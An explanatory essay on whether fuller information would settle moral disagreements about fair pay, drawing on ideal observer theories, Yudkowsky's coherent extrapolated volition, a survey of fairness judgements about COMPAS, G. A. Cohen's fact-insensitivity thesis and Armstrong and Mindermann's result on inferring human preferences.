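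Most real disputes involve disagreement about both facts and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes Stevenson's later example of a union and a company arguing over wages. The two sides want different things, but they may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits. In Stevenson's view, such a dispute ends when their attitudes agree, even if some of the facts remain unsettled. Ruth and Tom could both vote to raise care workers' pay because the city has too few care workers, without agreeing on whether the old pay was unfair.

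One can ask Stevenson's question without accepting his view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, would say that Ruth and Tom hold conflicting beliefs about fairness, but they can still ask whether this conflict would remain if Ruth and Tom agreed on everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist in ideal circumstances.

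It is too early to call Ruth and Tom's disagreement radical, because their graph does not show why women go into care work. If the city's application records showed that managers at the refuse depots had turned women away, Tom might well change his mind about the $9,000.

### What would people want if they knew more?

Some philosophers have tried to define what is good or right by what people would want under better conditions. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every consequence vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

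Peter Railton (1986) defined a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. With full information, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. Railton moved from a person's good to what is morally right by counting everyone's interests equally. Michael Smith (1994) held that an act is right if all fully rational people would want it done in the circumstances. He hoped that they would converge, partly because moral argument has already brought people to agree on once-divisive matters such as slavery.

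None of these theories relies on facts alone. Firth removes personal stakes, Railton adds equal concern for everybody, and Smith requires people to make their desires coherent. If Tom is a refuse collector, removing his stake in the outcome might change his mind. But a fully informed and impartial Tom might still think people should be paid according to the job they do. The pay scale would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition if some ideal observers approved of it and others disapproved.

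In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for a very powerful AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, since he asked for it only because he thought it held the diamond. Yudkowsky suggested the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

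The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. A strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%, so this is not a majority vote. It would also take more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, gives the example that nearly everyone might agree that an AI should not turn them into paperclips, even if they disagree about other things. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single theory of morality for everybody to find, and wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely" if people's wishes turned out too chaotic.

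That is a sensible precaution against an AI that imposes one side's values, but it does not make the AI neutral between Ruth and Tom. If their improved selves still disagreed and the AI therefore did nothing, the city would keep its current pay scale, which is what Tom wants. The result may also depend on how the programmers first define the extrapolation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable initial definitions might lead to different final ones.

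### What a survey found about the source of disagreement

There is some evidence that people who disagree about fairness reason in much the same way. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS takes into account, such as a defendant's current charges, school record and friends' arrests. The respondents rated how fair it was to use each kind in deciding on bail. They also rated eight of its properties:

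- whether a court can assess it reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether a person can change it by choice
- whether it can cause someone to breach bail
- whether using it can create a vicious cycle
- whether using it can harm groups that the law protects
- whether belonging to such a group can cause it

Of the 196 respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 95% thought it fair to use current charges. They split over personality, which 46% thought fair to use and 44% thought unfair.

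The researchers fitted one formula that predicted each fairness judgement from that person's eight ratings, with the same weights for everybody. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk respondents and 87% of the time for the other 380, whom a survey company had chosen to resemble the American population. It was also at least 80% accurate for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk group, which suggests that most of them did not weigh the properties very differently. The respondents disagreed much more about the properties themselves, especially the causal ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people's fairness judgements may differ mainly because of their beliefs about a feature rather than their moral reasoning, and hoped that better data on causes could therefore bring people closer to agreement.

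The 88% accuracy is partly due to people agreeing about some of the information anyway. In the Mechanical Turk group, guessing the majority's verdict on each of the ten kinds of information would have been right about 72% of the time. Using the ratings still removed more than half of the remaining errors.

A more serious problem is that one of the "beliefs", relevance, is close to a moral judgement. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds that a respondent would call a feature fair by 2.47, and no other property multiplied the odds by more than 1.29 per point. Someone who says that a defendant's school record is not "relevant for making this decision" may mean that a judge should not use it. Respondents may also have first decided that a feature was unfair and then rated its properties to match. A pilot survey that never mentioned fairness produced similar ratings, so the fairness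 question probably didn't distort them, but opinions that people already held could have.

The survey provides little evidence about the part of Ruth's objection that concerns sex. Two properties, whether group membership can cause a feature and whether using the feature can harm protected groups, did not significantly help to predict judgements once the formula included the other properties. But none of the ten features was race or sex, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not expect the same weights to hold in other situations or cultures. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of 39 studies, found that almost all the data came from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies were conducted in the United States.

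A more useful finding here is that respondents were more likely to think a feature fair if they believed that people could choose to change it. If Tom thinks any care worker could move to the refuse depot and Ruth thinks few could, they may share a view about responsibility and disagree only about how much choice the women had.

### Can facts support a principle on their own?

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that they cannot. His argument has three steps:

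1. If a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation relies on a more basic principle, which we would still accept if the fact turned out to be false.
3. We cannot go on giving more basic principles for ever. Anybody who is clear about what they believe and why must therefore hold some principles that rest on no facts.

*Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls the basic argument "a really simple one". A later post there, *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009), quotes Cohen applying his thesis to anyone's principles, "be they correct or not". The thesis therefore favours neither Ruth nor Tom.

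Suppose Tom says that the city should pay refuse collectors more because it could not fill the jobs otherwise. When Ruth asks why that matters, he says that a city should set wages so that its residents get the services they need. He would still hold this principle if the jobs were easy to fill, but it would no longer give him a reason to defend the higher wage. If he still defended it, he would have to hold another principle, such as that unpleasant work deserves more money. Ruth's objection also rests on a principle, perhaps that nobody should earn less because of what others expect of their sex.

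Their causal graph contains neither principle, so Cohen's argument gives a general reason to accept the claim by Zanna and colleagues that causal fairness relocates normative judgement. But the argument concerns how people justify their views, and does not show that people's most basic principles differ. Ruth and Tom might discover that they both care most about people having a fair chance to choose their work, and had only made different assumptions about how the city recruits. In that case, more facts could end their dispute even if Cohen is right.

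Cohen's critics have asked what kind of principle survives his argument. In *COHEN TO THE RESCUE!*, Pogge (2008) distinguishes principles that mention facts in their content from principles that apply only if certain facts hold. For example, Ruth and Tom could both accept that pay may follow occupation where people choose their occupations freely. That principle mentions a fact, but someone could accept it whatever a particular city is like. To apply it, Ruth and Tom would have to find out how freely the city's workers chose their occupations.

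*How Insensitive* objects that rewriting "this fact supports this principle" as "if this is a fact, then this principle holds" is trivial and explains nothing. It allows that a more general principle can support a more specific one, and that we can sometimes see directly what is valuable in light of the facts. Ruth may have come to think the pay was unfair by watching a care worker at the end of a night shift, without applying a principle she already had. That is a believable account of how people form moral views, but it does not help her much with Tom, who could watch the same shift and see hard work at a reasonable wage.

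*On the Theoretical Significance of G. A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* (2017) argues that Cohen's thesis gives considerable support to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic principles rather than one. If pluralism is right, Ruth and Tom might both want the city to fill its vacancies and want to free pay from expectations about sex, but weigh these aims differently. An economist could tell them how many vacancies a new pay scale would cause, but they would still have to decide how many were worth accepting.

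### Disagreements that may survive full information

Whether people's basic principles really differ is partly a question for psychology. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) looked for an actual disagreement that better information would not remove. According to *Moral Disagreement*, they relied on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North.

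The psychologists attributed the difference to a southern "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies in places such as Scotland, where thieves were less likely to steal cattle from a man with a reputation for violent revenge. Doris and Plakias argue that southerners and northerners could know the same non-moral facts, make no obvious mistakes in reasoning, and still disagree about whether an insult justifies violence. The philosopher Richard Brandt had reached a similar conclusion in 1954 after studying the Hopi, a Native American people. He thought that differences in factual belief could not explain why some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans.

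Defenders of convergence reply that the southerners may not have reflected enough. People who tried to make all their moral views fit together might give up the idea that insults justify violence, and the psychologists did not test this. *Moral Disagreement* also reports the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that it is too early to despair of agreement, since people have pursued secular ethics for a relatively short time. Another reply is that both sides of such disputes share the same underlying values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, criticises one version of this reply.

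Doris and his colleagues accept that their conclusion is tentative. But the appeal to better reflection has a weakness too, because philosophers disagree about what good reflection requires and about whether letting emotions influence a moral judgement is a mistake. Unless somebody says in advance what counts as enough reflection, defenders of convergence can dismiss any disagreement by saying that one side needs to think harder.

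The study of honour is only indirect evidence about Ruth and Tom, but it suggests that upbringing could have given them different attitudes without leaving either ignorant or irrational. Perhaps Tom's family prized a good wage for hard outdoor work, while Ruth's mother spent her life in an underpaid job that nobody expected a man to do. Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving people on both sides of a real pay dispute the same detailed information, letting them discuss it at length, and recording how many still disagreed.

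### Can an observer tell what people value?

To predict what people would want if they knew more, an AI first has to work out which of their choices are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an AI cannot identify these mistakes from behaviour alone.

They describe a person with two components. A *reward function* states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* turns these values into behaviour, with whatever biases and errors the person has. An observer sees only the behaviour. Consider a woman who became a care worker although the refuse depot paid more. At least four explanations fit:

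- She prefers care work and chose well.
- She would be happier at the depot but chose badly.
- She has no preference and acts out of habit.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching a person for longer would not help identify their reward function, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict exactly what the person will do in every situation.

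Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation, cannot distinguish the woman's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. If we take any sensible explanation of her behaviour, reverse all her values, and make her planner aim for the worst result instead of the best, her behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

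Preferring simpler explanations may even lead us to absurd ones. The explanation that she values nothing and merely behaves as she does is little longer than a description of her behaviour. A believable explanation has to include the strength of each of her biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that believable explanations are therefore longer, but they do not prove it. Their results also assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a set of values, take little code.

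Armstrong and Mindermann say this is "no reason for despair". People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what human beings tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and an AI could use them too. The theorem shows only that the AI cannot learn all of them by watching people.

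This matters for Ruth and Tom because one of their apparently factual disagreements is about what the care workers want. Tom says they chose care work because they prefer it, while Ruth says many chose it because they grew up expecting to and would be happier elsewhere. Evidence can settle whether the depots turned women away and whether the women knew what the jobs paid. Asking the women would also help, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

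If Ruth and Tom share the usual assumptions about human motives, they will probably agree about most of the women. They may still disagree about a woman who says she is content but would have chosen the depot if her parents had raised her differently. Her upbringing affected her choice, but that doesn't show which of the two upbringings would have led her to what she really wants.
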